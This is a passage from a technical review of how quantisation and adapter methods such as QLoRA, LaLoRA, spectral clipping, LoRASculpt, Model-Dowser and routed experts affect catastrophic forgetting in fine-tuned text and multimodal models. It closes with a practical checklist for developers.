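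Less learning may explain some of the LoRA results described earlier, but it does not explain this one, because the 4-bit model solved 40% of the programming problems after the last stage and the 16-bit model solved only 20%. The 16-bit run both learned less and forgot more, so it may simply have gone badly. Zhang and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.0002, at every precision, and ran each setting once. A rate that suited the 16-bit model poorly in the later stages would produce similar results. Repeating the runs with several seeds and learning rates would show whether precision was responsible.

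Much of the drop in the models' scores may have occurred because they stopped answering in the right form. Replaying 0.1% of the earlier examples raised the score on the language questions after maths training from 45% to 65%. So few examples could hardly have retaught the model what it needed for eight different tests, but they could have restored the form of its answers. The gap between precisions might then reflect how easily each model stopped using the right form. A brief retraining test like the one Zheng and colleagues used would help to check this.

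The paper's advice on replay is contradictory. Its abstract says that quantised models need less replay than the 16-bit model for comparable retention, but also recommends more replay for quantised models in maths and code (10–20% instead of 5–10%). The conclusion says that higher-precision models need minimal replay, although the 16-bit model forgot the most without it. A little replay seems to help at any precision, but these results do not support using a different amount for 4-bit models.

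### Rounding noise as a regulariser

Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that rounding noise acts as regularisation, making the model less likely to overfit to each new task and so less likely to overwrite the old ones, but they did not measure overfitting. The models also saw each example only once per stage, which makes overfitting less likely than training for many passes would.

QLoRA rounds the weights once, before training, so the rounding errors stay the same throughout and the adapter can learn to compensate for them. The errors change the starting point of training more than they add noise to it. Quantisation is usually compared to dropout, but dropout switches off a different random selection of a network's values at every training step.

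*Encoding Invisible Causation for Bridge Diagnostic Agents* (2026) reports that QLoRA was 2.57% more accurate than LoRA at classification on a balanced dataset and 1.16% less accurate on an unbalanced one. It offers a related explanation, arguing that restricting each weight to 16 values forces the model to learn coarser and more general patterns. But QLoRA freezes those weights, and the trained adapter has the same capacity in both methods.

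Quantising the adapter would restrict what the model can learn, and *BQ-LoRA* tests this by limiting the adapter's entries to two values. In its main comparison, perplexity on unseen text was 9.86, against 10.39 for QLoRA. On another dataset the two were nearly equal, at 10.10 and 10.16, and average benchmark scores differed by about half a point. Constraining the adapter may therefore help a little in some cases, but these results are not evidence that rounding the frozen weights helps.

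If quantisation noise protects against forgetting, 4-bit weights should give much more protection than 8-bit weights, because the steps between their permitted values are roughly sixteen times as wide. Zhang and colleagues did find the best retention without replay at 4 bits, but they report the best overall balance of learning and retention at 8 bits. A researcher could test the noise explanation simply by adding random errors to 16-bit weights before training, matching the size of the errors from 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation. If those models also forgot less, the explanation would be much more convincing.

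Learning rate can easily have a larger effect than precision. In *Max-Window Scale Estimation for Near-Lossless HiF8 W8A8 Quantization-Aware Training*, Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2026) continued training all the weights of a 1-billion-parameter text model in two separate runs. One run used 16-bit precision, and the other rounded about 60% of the weights, and the activations they multiply, to 8 bits at each step.

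| Learning rate | MMLU, 16-bit | MMLU, 8-bit | ARC-Challenge, 16-bit | ARC-Challenge, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 33.6% | 32.5% |
| 0.00001 | 43.4% | 43.2% | 36.8% | 36.7% |

Raising the learning rate lowered the 16-bit model's MMLU score by 16.7 points, almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Rounding never changed the score by more than 0.2 points. Cheng and colleagues at first missed the forgetting because they compared their 8-bit models with a 16-bit model that had forgotten just as much. The four-score comparison avoids this mistake by including "before" scores. On ARC-Challenge, rounding lowered the score by 1.1 points at the higher learning rate and 0.1 at the lower. A protective effect would produce the opposite pattern, though a difference this small may be chance.

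### Flat minima

Research on pretraining has found a link between rounding loss and forgetting, because both depend on how sensitive the model is to changes in its weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation. Let θ be all the weights of a pretrained model, L its loss on general text and Δ any small change to the weights. Long pretraining brings the model close to a minimum of L, where the slope is nearly zero, so the rise in loss depends mainly on the curvature:

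L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½·ΔᵀHΔ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A weight change of a given size raises the loss less at a flat minimum, where the curvature is low, than at a sharp one. The change, Δ, can be the update from fine-tuning or the error from rounding.

Watts and colleagues looked for flatter minima with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. SAM takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, but using it only in the last tenth of pretraining kept much of the benefit.

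The experiments used text models with 20 to 150 million parameters, in more than 3,500 fine-tuning runs that updated all the weights. Fine-tuning one 60-million-parameter model on code raised its loss on general text by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after pretraining with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), at the same level of performance on code. SAM also reduced the damage from 4-bit quantisation, by a factor of two to three in the models with the longest pretraining. A higher peak learning rate in pretraining reduced both forgetting and quantisation damage, as did a shorter final phase of lowering the rate.

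The effect was smaller in OLMo-2-1B, an existing model that the researchers trained further on 50 billion tokens. The SAM version started slightly behind the ordinary version, with an average benchmark score of 42.9 against 43.2, but lost 40% less when converted to NF4. In separate fine-tuning runs, matched for how much each version learned, the SAM version forgot 31% less after maths training and 35% less after general instruction training, but no less after training on music data.

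Longer pretraining made the small models more vulnerable to both rounding loss and forgetting. This may help explain SmolLM2's large rounding loss, since its developers trained it on about 11 trillion tokens, or some 6,500 per parameter. Developers could also treat a large rounding loss as a warning that a model may forget easily, but nobody seems to have tested how well one predicts the other across ordinary released models.

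The approximation also suggests when rounding and training would make each other worse. If q is the rounding error and Δ the change from training, the combined rise in loss is

½·qᵀHq + ½·ΔᵀHΔ + qᵀHΔ

The first two terms are the increases in loss from training and rounding separately, and the third is their interaction. In an invented example with a single weight, H = 2 and Δ = 0.5, training alone raises the loss by 0.25, and a rounding error of 0.3 alone raises it by 0.09. Together they raise it by 0.64, because both move the weight in the same direction. If the rounding error is −0.3, the combined rise is only 0.04, less than from rounding alone. With millions of weights and rounding errors unrelated to the training, the positive and negative interactions should mostly cancel.

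On this view, 4-bit weights would reduce forgetting mainly when the adapter counteracts the rounding errors. Rounding would not make the minimum flatter, because in this approximation the curvature is the same everywhere. In the experiments, the approximation usually overestimated the damage and became less accurate at high fine-tuning learning rates. Watts and colleagues measured rounding and fine-tuning separately and left adapters for future work, so they did not test whether a flatter base model forgets less under QLoRA.

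### The missing multimodal experiment

No published study seems to vary the precision of a multimodal model and measure how much it forgets. Zhang and colleagues say their results may not extend to multimodal learning. Quantisation could affect forgetting differently in multimodal models than in text models, and the effect could depend on whether the developer also quantises the vision encoder, which is highly sensitive to rounding for its size.

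Lin and colleagues came closest to measuring whether quantisation affects forgetting. They fine-tuned InternVL2.5-8B in both 16 and 4 bits, but tested each adapter only on the kind of question it had trained on. A first measurement of forgetting in 16 and 4 bits would require no further training, only testing the medical-image adapters on questions about charts and comparing each score with that of the untuned model at the same precision.

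## Ways to reduce forgetting with adapters

Researchers have tried to protect a model's older abilities by limiting the adapter's weights, choosing which weights to train, sending different inputs to different adapters, and changing the answers the model learns from. The experiments in this section seem to have used unquantised weights, so the remarks on QLoRA are inferences from the steps each method adds to training.

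### Penalising changes to important adapter weights

Some adapter weights can change a lot without affecting the model's answers to old questions, while small changes to others make those answers noticeably worse. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaLoRA, a method that estimates before training starts which weights are sensitive.

The developer attaches a new adapter and runs a few examples of old tasks through the model. For each adapter weight, the software calculates the gradient of the correct answers' log-probability and squares it to get an importance F. Training on the new task then minimises

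loss = task loss + (λ/2)·[Σ F_A·(A − A₀)² + Σ F_B·(B − B₀)²]

The sums run over all entries of A and B, A₀ and B₀ are the starting values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The name refers to the Laplace approximation, which here treats the loss on the old tasks as a bowl centred on the starting weights. The penalty simplifies the ½·ΔᵀHΔ from the previous section by using F in place of the curvature and ignoring interactions between weights.

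In the toy rank-1 adapter from the section on LoRA, A = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose an old example has the input (0, 1), and the gradient with respect to the output is (2, 0.1). A maps the input to 0.8, so the gradients for the two entries of B are 1.6 and 0.08, and their importances are 2.56 and 0.0064. With λ = 1, moving the first entry by 0.1 adds 0.0128 to the loss. Moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.000032, so training can change it almost freely.

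In practice the penalty acts only on B. Because B starts at zero, the gradient for A is zero at that point, and so is its importance, F_A. This matches the paper's measurements, in which 2,752,512 adapter weights had an importance of exactly zero, the same as the number of entries in A across the adapted matrices. Sliwa and colleagues describe these weights as flexible, but changing A affects the output once B is no longer zero. It also makes the importances for B out of date, since they were calculated using the starting value of A.

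The main experiment trained the text model Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K for 15 epochs, with rank-16 adapters on the query and key matrices. Four examples from each of HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge were enough to estimate the importances. The average score on the three tests was 60.9% after plain LoRA and 64.9% after LaLoRA. Maths accuracy was 24.8% after plain LoRA and 24.0% after LaLoRA, a difference within the variation between runs. Estimating the importances from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone also reduced forgetting on all three tests, so the protection extends beyond the task that supplied the examples.

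A penalty that treats every adapter weight as equally important raised the general average to 63.3% with no loss in maths, so it achieved more than half of LaLoRA's gain. Weighting by importance mattered more when the penalties were strong. When both methods kept the general average at 65.7%, maths accuracy was 24.9% with LaLoRA and at most 19.1% with the equal penalty. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the two penalties performed about equally well.

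Sliwa and colleagues also tested Flat-LoRA, which adds random noise during fine-tuning to find flatter minima. Its best setting improved the general average by only 0.7 points. Watts and colleagues did reduce forgetting with flatter minima, but they flattened the base model before fine-tuning.

LaLoRA's penalty adds only 0.006 seconds to a training step of about 0.8 seconds and uses 40 MB of memory. It should work with QLoRA, which already calculates gradients for A and B. However, the penalty would pull the model towards the 4-bit base, including its rounding errors, which might make it harder for the adapter to correct them.

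### Capping the adapter's strength

Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced forgetting by weakening intruder dimensions in finished models. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, limit the adapter's strength while it trains. They write the adapter as U·S·Vᵀ, where S holds r trainable strengths, and clip each strength s during training:

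s ← min(max(s, 0), cap)

The cap is a chosen quantile of the strengths in the original matrix, so it adjusts to each layer. A second penalty keeps the columns of U and of V at right angles and length 1. Without it, the columns could grow longer during training and make the cap ineffective.

In the earlier 4 × 4 example, the original strengths were 4, 3, 2 and 1, and an update of strength 10 created an intruder. With a cap of 2.5, the median of the original strengths, the strongest direction of the new matrix has a cosine of 0.78 instead of 0.58 with an original direction, so it no longer counts as an intruder at the threshold of 0.6.

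Wi and Park trained the text model Llama-2-7B on eight sets of commonsense questions. Perplexity on a collection of books was 6.61 before training, 11.36 after plain LoRA and 8.29 with clipping, so clipping prevented about two thirds of the increase. Clipping also raised average accuracy on the commonsense questions from 77.6% to 81.0%. The same comparison on the older LLaMA-7B gave perplexities of 6.66, 8.69 and 7.79.

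A test on RoBERTa shows how much of the benefit comes from the cap and how much from giving the adapter separate strengths. After RoBERTa was trained to recognise paraphrases, its accuracy on text like its original training data fell from 61.6% to 3.8% with plain LoRA, to 17.6% with separate strengths but no cap, and to 32.0% with the full method. The cap helped considerably, but the model still kept only about half its original accuracy.

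The theoretical argument for clipping is weaker than these results. Its bound on forgetting multiplies the size of the adapter by the lowest curvature in any direction, which is probably close to zero in a large network, so the bound doesn't rule out a large adapter that causes almost no forgetting. A lower learning rate or a smaller α would also tend to keep the adapter weak, so a comparison with tuned values of both would show how much clipping adds.

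The method needs one singular value decomposition of each original matrix before training and adds only r trainable parameters per matrix. It doesn't change the frozen weights, so a developer should be able to use it with QLoRA by calculating the caps before or after quantising the base model.

### Sparse adapters for multimodal models

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LoRASculpt*, worked with a multimodal model, LLaVA-1.5. After a warm-up period, their method keeps the largest 10% of the entries in A and in B, sets the rest to zero and trains only those that remain. If the positions are independent, the expected share of non-zero entries in the product BA is at most

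1 − (1 − s_A·s_B)^r

where s_A and s_B are the shares kept. At rank 32 this is 1 − 0.99³² = 27.5%, so the adapter leaves nearly three quarters of the entries in each original matrix unchanged. At rank 64 the figure rises to 47%.

A penalty also discourages changes to large original weights, on the assumption that these matter most:

loss = task loss + λ·‖M ⊙ (BA)‖

M has one entry for each original weight, and larger weights have higher entries. The formula for M uses a logarithm, which flattens the differences. A weight equal to 0.01 of the matrix's norm gets a value of 0.21, and one a hundred times smaller gets 0.11. This may be why the penalty adds little. In a rank-32 run, sparsity alone raised the average on four general image tests from 44.8% to 54.7%, and adding the penalty raised it to 56.1%. The untuned model scored 61.1%.

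The new task in that run was IconQA, a set of questions about diagrams. LoRASculpt scored 85.3% on it and plain LoRA scored 82.5%, so LoRASculpt's better retention did not come from learning less of the new task.

The largest difference appeared at rank 64, where Liang and colleagues also varied how they trained the projector.

| Decoder | Projector | General image tests | IconQA |
|---|---|---|---|
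| Untuned | Untuned | 61.1% | 23.2% |
| LoRA | All weights trained | 5.1% | 37.2% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 1.4% | 81.6% |
| LoRA | Frozen | 50.8% | 84.6% |
| LoRASculpt | All weights trained | 55.3% | 84.7% |
| LoRASculpt | LoRA with a similar penalty | 59.6% | 85.3% |

Freezing the projector recovered 46 of the 50 points between the second and fifth rows. The near-zero scores probably reflect unusable answers more than lost knowledge. IconQA's answers are single letters, and a model that replies with a letter fails almost any open question about a photograph.

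LoRASculpt should work on a 4-bit base, but its penalty could use up much of the memory that QLoRA saves. Liang and colleagues apply LoRASculpt to the query, key and value matrices, which have about 1.6 billion weights in a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. Storing M for all of them at 16 bits would take 3.2 GB. The software could instead recalculate M from the 4-bit weights at each step, but this would slow training. Using sparsity without the penalty avoids the extra memory and computation and gives most of the benefit.

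### Choosing which original weights to train

Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*, use no adapter. They train a small share of the original weights, chosen because changing them should have little effect on the model's output. The score for the weight that connects input j to output i of a layer is

score = ‖J_i‖ · |W_ij| · |h_j|

Here h_j is the size of the input, and J_i measures how strongly the model's final output responds to the layer's output i. Suppose two weights are both 0.05 and J_i is 2 for both. If the first has an input of 3 and the second an input of 0.1, their scores are 0.3 and 0.01, so the second is safer to change.

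Calculating the scores requires no data from earlier tasks. The model generates 64 prompts from random tokens, and the software averages the scores over them. It estimates J using random combinations of the outputs, which takes a few backward passes instead of one for each output. The rankings were close to those from real questions (rank correlation 0.89). Training then updates only the lowest-scoring weights in each layer, typically the bottom 10%.

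In one experiment, Hwang and colleagues trained the decoder of NVILA-Lite-2B, a small multimodal model, to classify pictures from the ImageNet-R dataset. They also tried choosing the weights at random.

| Weights trained | General image tests | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 22.2% |
| All | 13.8% | 92.3% |
| Random 10% | 54.5% | 90.7% |
| Lowest-scoring 10% | 56.6% | 90.5% |
| Random 50% | 39.2% | 92.2% |
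| Lowest-scoring 50% | 47.5% | 92.2% |

Most of Model-Dowser's protection against forgetting comes from training fewer weights. Choosing those weights by score instead of at random added only 2.1 points when 10% of the weights were trained, but 8.3 points when 50% were. The main comparisons are with full fine-tuning, other sparse methods and methods that merge old and new weights, so they do not show whether Model-Dowser causes less forgetting than LoRA.

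Model-Dowser conflicts with QLoRA because it has to change the original weights, and each step's change is so small that rounding to 4 bits would cancel it. Saving up the changes and rounding only at the end might not help either. At the learning rate of 0.00002 that Hwang and colleagues used, Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.00002 per step, and their runs lasted about 390 steps. Even a weight that rose at every step would gain only about 0.008, while the third weight in the earlier four-weight example would have to rise by 0.009 to reach the next permitted value. Real blocks often have smaller gaps between permitted values, but few weights move in the same direction at every step.

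A developer could keep the selected weights in higher precision. In a decoder with 8 billion weights, 10% of the weights, with their gradients and Adam's averages, would take 12.8 GB. This is about three times as much as the 4-bit decoder and far more than a rank-16 adapter. An adapter cannot reproduce the same update exactly, because a change to scattered individual weights usually has a high rank.

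### Separate experts for different inputs

An adapter can also protect an earlier task by using different parameters for new inputs. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* divides the adapter into several smaller ones, called experts. A router, a small trained matrix, scores the experts for each input and activates the highest-scoring few. A typical setup has eight experts of rank 4, for a total rank of 32, with two active at a time. Only the active experts receive gradients, so training on one kind of image can leave the experts for another kind largely unchanged.

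This basic design is called MoELoRA. The paper's own version, MoE-SVD, starts each expert from a different part of the original matrix's singular value decomposition. Because these experts do not start at zero, the method subtracts their average contribution from the frozen weights:

h = (W − W_res)x + s·Σ R_i(x)·B_i(A_i x)

The sum covers the active experts, R_i(x) is the share the router gives to expert i, and s is a constant. W_res is correct only on average. With two of eight experts active, an expert's mean share is 0.125, but the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the output for a particular input can differ from the base model's even before training. MoE-SVD reduces this error by making the experts' starting values smaller.

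In the forgetting test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was fine-tuned on Harvard-FairVLMed, a medical dataset that covers eye images, and then on PathVQA, which covers pathology. After 15 epochs on PathVQA, accuracy on Harvard-FairVLMed had fallen by over 50% with LoRA, over 20% with MoELoRA and 5% with MoE-SVD. These differences are large, but they come from one pair of datasets in one order. The test measured forgetting of an earlier fine-tuning dataset, so it does not show whether experts preserve the model's general abilities. A fair comparison would also need each method's final accuracy on PathVQA.

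MoE-SVD used 32.6 GB and took about 29 hours per epoch on one A100 GPU, almost the same as MoELoRA. The combination of experts depends on the input, so a developer cannot merge them into a single matrix, and the extra computation remains during inference.

MoELoRA should work on an ordinary 4-bit base. For MoE-SVD, the developer would have to subtract W_res before quantising, so switching off the experts would no longer restore the ordinary 4-bit model. LoftQ has the same problem. If users always know which task they are working on, a separate adapter for each task is simpler. Training a new adapter cannot damage the old one as long as everything outside the adapters stays frozen.

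### Learning from the model's own answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the target answers come from people or other models, and the model being trained may assign their wording a very low probability. On-policy reinforcement learning uses answers that the current model generates, so it can require a much smaller change in the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model has to count five birds, and its possible answers have the probabilities in the first column. The second column shows the probabilities after training that removes the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones. The third shows them after supervised training on a dataset where the answer is always "5".

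| Answer | Before | Own correct answers | Supervised, "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are five birds." | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| "Five" | 20% | 33% | 0% |
| "5" | 10% | 17% | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Both trained models are always right. Their KL divergence from the original model, the quantity in the KL penalty, is log(1/0.6) = 0.51 in the second column and log(1/0.1) = 2.30 in the third. No model that is always right can have a divergence below 0.51. Real reinforcement learning won't reach exactly this minimum, because it tends to favour answers that are already common. But even a model that always said "There are five birds." would have a divergence of only 1.20.

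Many reinforcement learning methods also compare each answer's reward with the average for the same question. Once all sampled answers are correct, their rewards are equal, so the question no longer changes the weights. Supervised training, however, continues to push the probability of the reference answer towards 100%.

Reinforcement learning could prevent the kind of damage that Zhu and colleagues saw when a model trained on counting began to answer other requests with numbers. If the reward accepts any correct wording, training puts little pressure on the model to change its style. This advantage shrinks if the reward requires a fixed format. Staying close to the base model on the training questions also does not guarantee similar behaviour on other questions. A comparison with supervised training on a multimodal model such as Qwen2.5-VL therefore needs held-out tests, and should compare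 the two methods at points where they have learned the new task equally well.

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of eight will contain a correct one about 8% of the time. Reinforcement learning suits tasks with answers that a program can check, such as counting or reading a chart, and is of little use for teaching an unfamiliar language or facts the model has never seen. It also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate several answers to every question.

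QLoRA works with on-policy training, as the *QeRL* experiments showed for text models. The answers should come from the same 4-bit base and adapter used in training. If separate software generates them from a merged or differently rounded model, the training is no longer fully on-policy.

An option that takes less compute is to have the model answer each training question several times, then fine-tune it as usual on the correct answers. These answers gradually become less typical of the model as it changes, but they start much closer to its style than most outside data.

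### Whether complex methods beat simple ones

Most of these papers compare a carefully designed method with a baseline that nobody tuned to reduce forgetting. For example, Sliwa and colleagues chose plain LoRA's learning rate and batch size from three combinations, based only on maths accuracy. In their runs on Llama-3.1-8B, plain LoRA's maths accuracy peaked at epoch 7, so stopping there would have avoided further forgetting without reducing what the model learned.

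Liang and colleagues fixed the learning rates and used a single strength for the rival penalties, but tried several values for each setting of their own method, LoRASculpt. LoRASculpt's lead over plain LoRA on the general tests also shrank with rank, from 50 points at rank 64 to 11 at rank 32 and 2.5 at rank 16. Plain LoRA learned IconQA better at rank 16 than at either higher rank, so a developer who tuned the rank on IconQA would have seen only the 2.5-point lead.

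Hwang and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, 20 times the rate at which Li and colleagues trained a whole decoder with little forgetting. The lower rate is the obvious baseline to try, though it might not work as well in Hwang and colleagues' setup because the models and datasets differ.

The LaLoRA paper also lacks a comparison with data mixing. LaLoRA needs examples of old tasks to calculate its importances, and a developer who has such examples could just add them to the training data. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiments by Zhang and colleagues, replaying just 0.1% of earlier examples recovered much of the lost accuracy. LaLoRA might still be better when old examples are very scarce, or the two methods might work well together.

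These methods may therefore be useful additions to a well-tuned run, but the experiments do not show that they can replace one.

### What to try first and what to check

A QLoRA developer can start with the cheapest measures and stop once the losses are acceptable:

1. Test the 4-bit model before training. Put adapters on the decoder only, freeze the encoder and projector, and start with a moderate rank such as 16. Train at several learning rates, save the model regularly, and choose the version that forgets least among those that learn the task well enough.
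2. Mix in general examples with varied questions, including some refusals of harmful requests about images.
3. If the model must learn several tasks in turn, keep a separate adapter for each.
4. Add a KL penalty towards the model with its adapter off, or a simple penalty on the size of the adapter's weights.
5. If a program can check the answers and the model is sometimes right, train on its own correct answers or use reinforcement learning.
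6. Try LaLoRA or spectral clipping next, since both add little to the cost of training. Sparse adapters are also fairly simple if the developer leaves out LoRASculpt's penalty. Routed experts make sense mainly when one model has to handle several kinds of input without being told which is which.

If the task needs changes to the encoder or projector, the developer can train them in a separate run and compare the general scores with those from the frozen version. Model-Dowser is an option only if the developer has enough memory to train the original weights in higher precision.

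After training, the developer should switch the adapter off and confirm that the outputs match those of the 4-bit base. A difference beyond tiny numerical variation suggests that training changed something else, such as the projector or the embedding table. The developer should then switch the adapter back on and repeat the tests from before training, using the same prompts and precision. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a small change in the average may be chance. Comparing the answers question by question makes it easier to tell whether it is.

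The tests should include tasks where the model writes freely, because multiple-choice scores can stay normal even if the model produces only blank lines. Reading a few dozen captions and answers is often the quickest way to notice a new pattern in the model's output. Safety tests should include both harmful and harmless requests, with and without images.

If the model seems to have lost an old ability, the developer can try Zheng and colleagues' brief retraining test on a copy of it. If the ability returns quickly, mixing in a few old examples may be enough to restore it. After merging the adapter or converting the model to another format, the developer should repeat the tests on both old and new tasks, since rounding can erase part of what the model has just learned.
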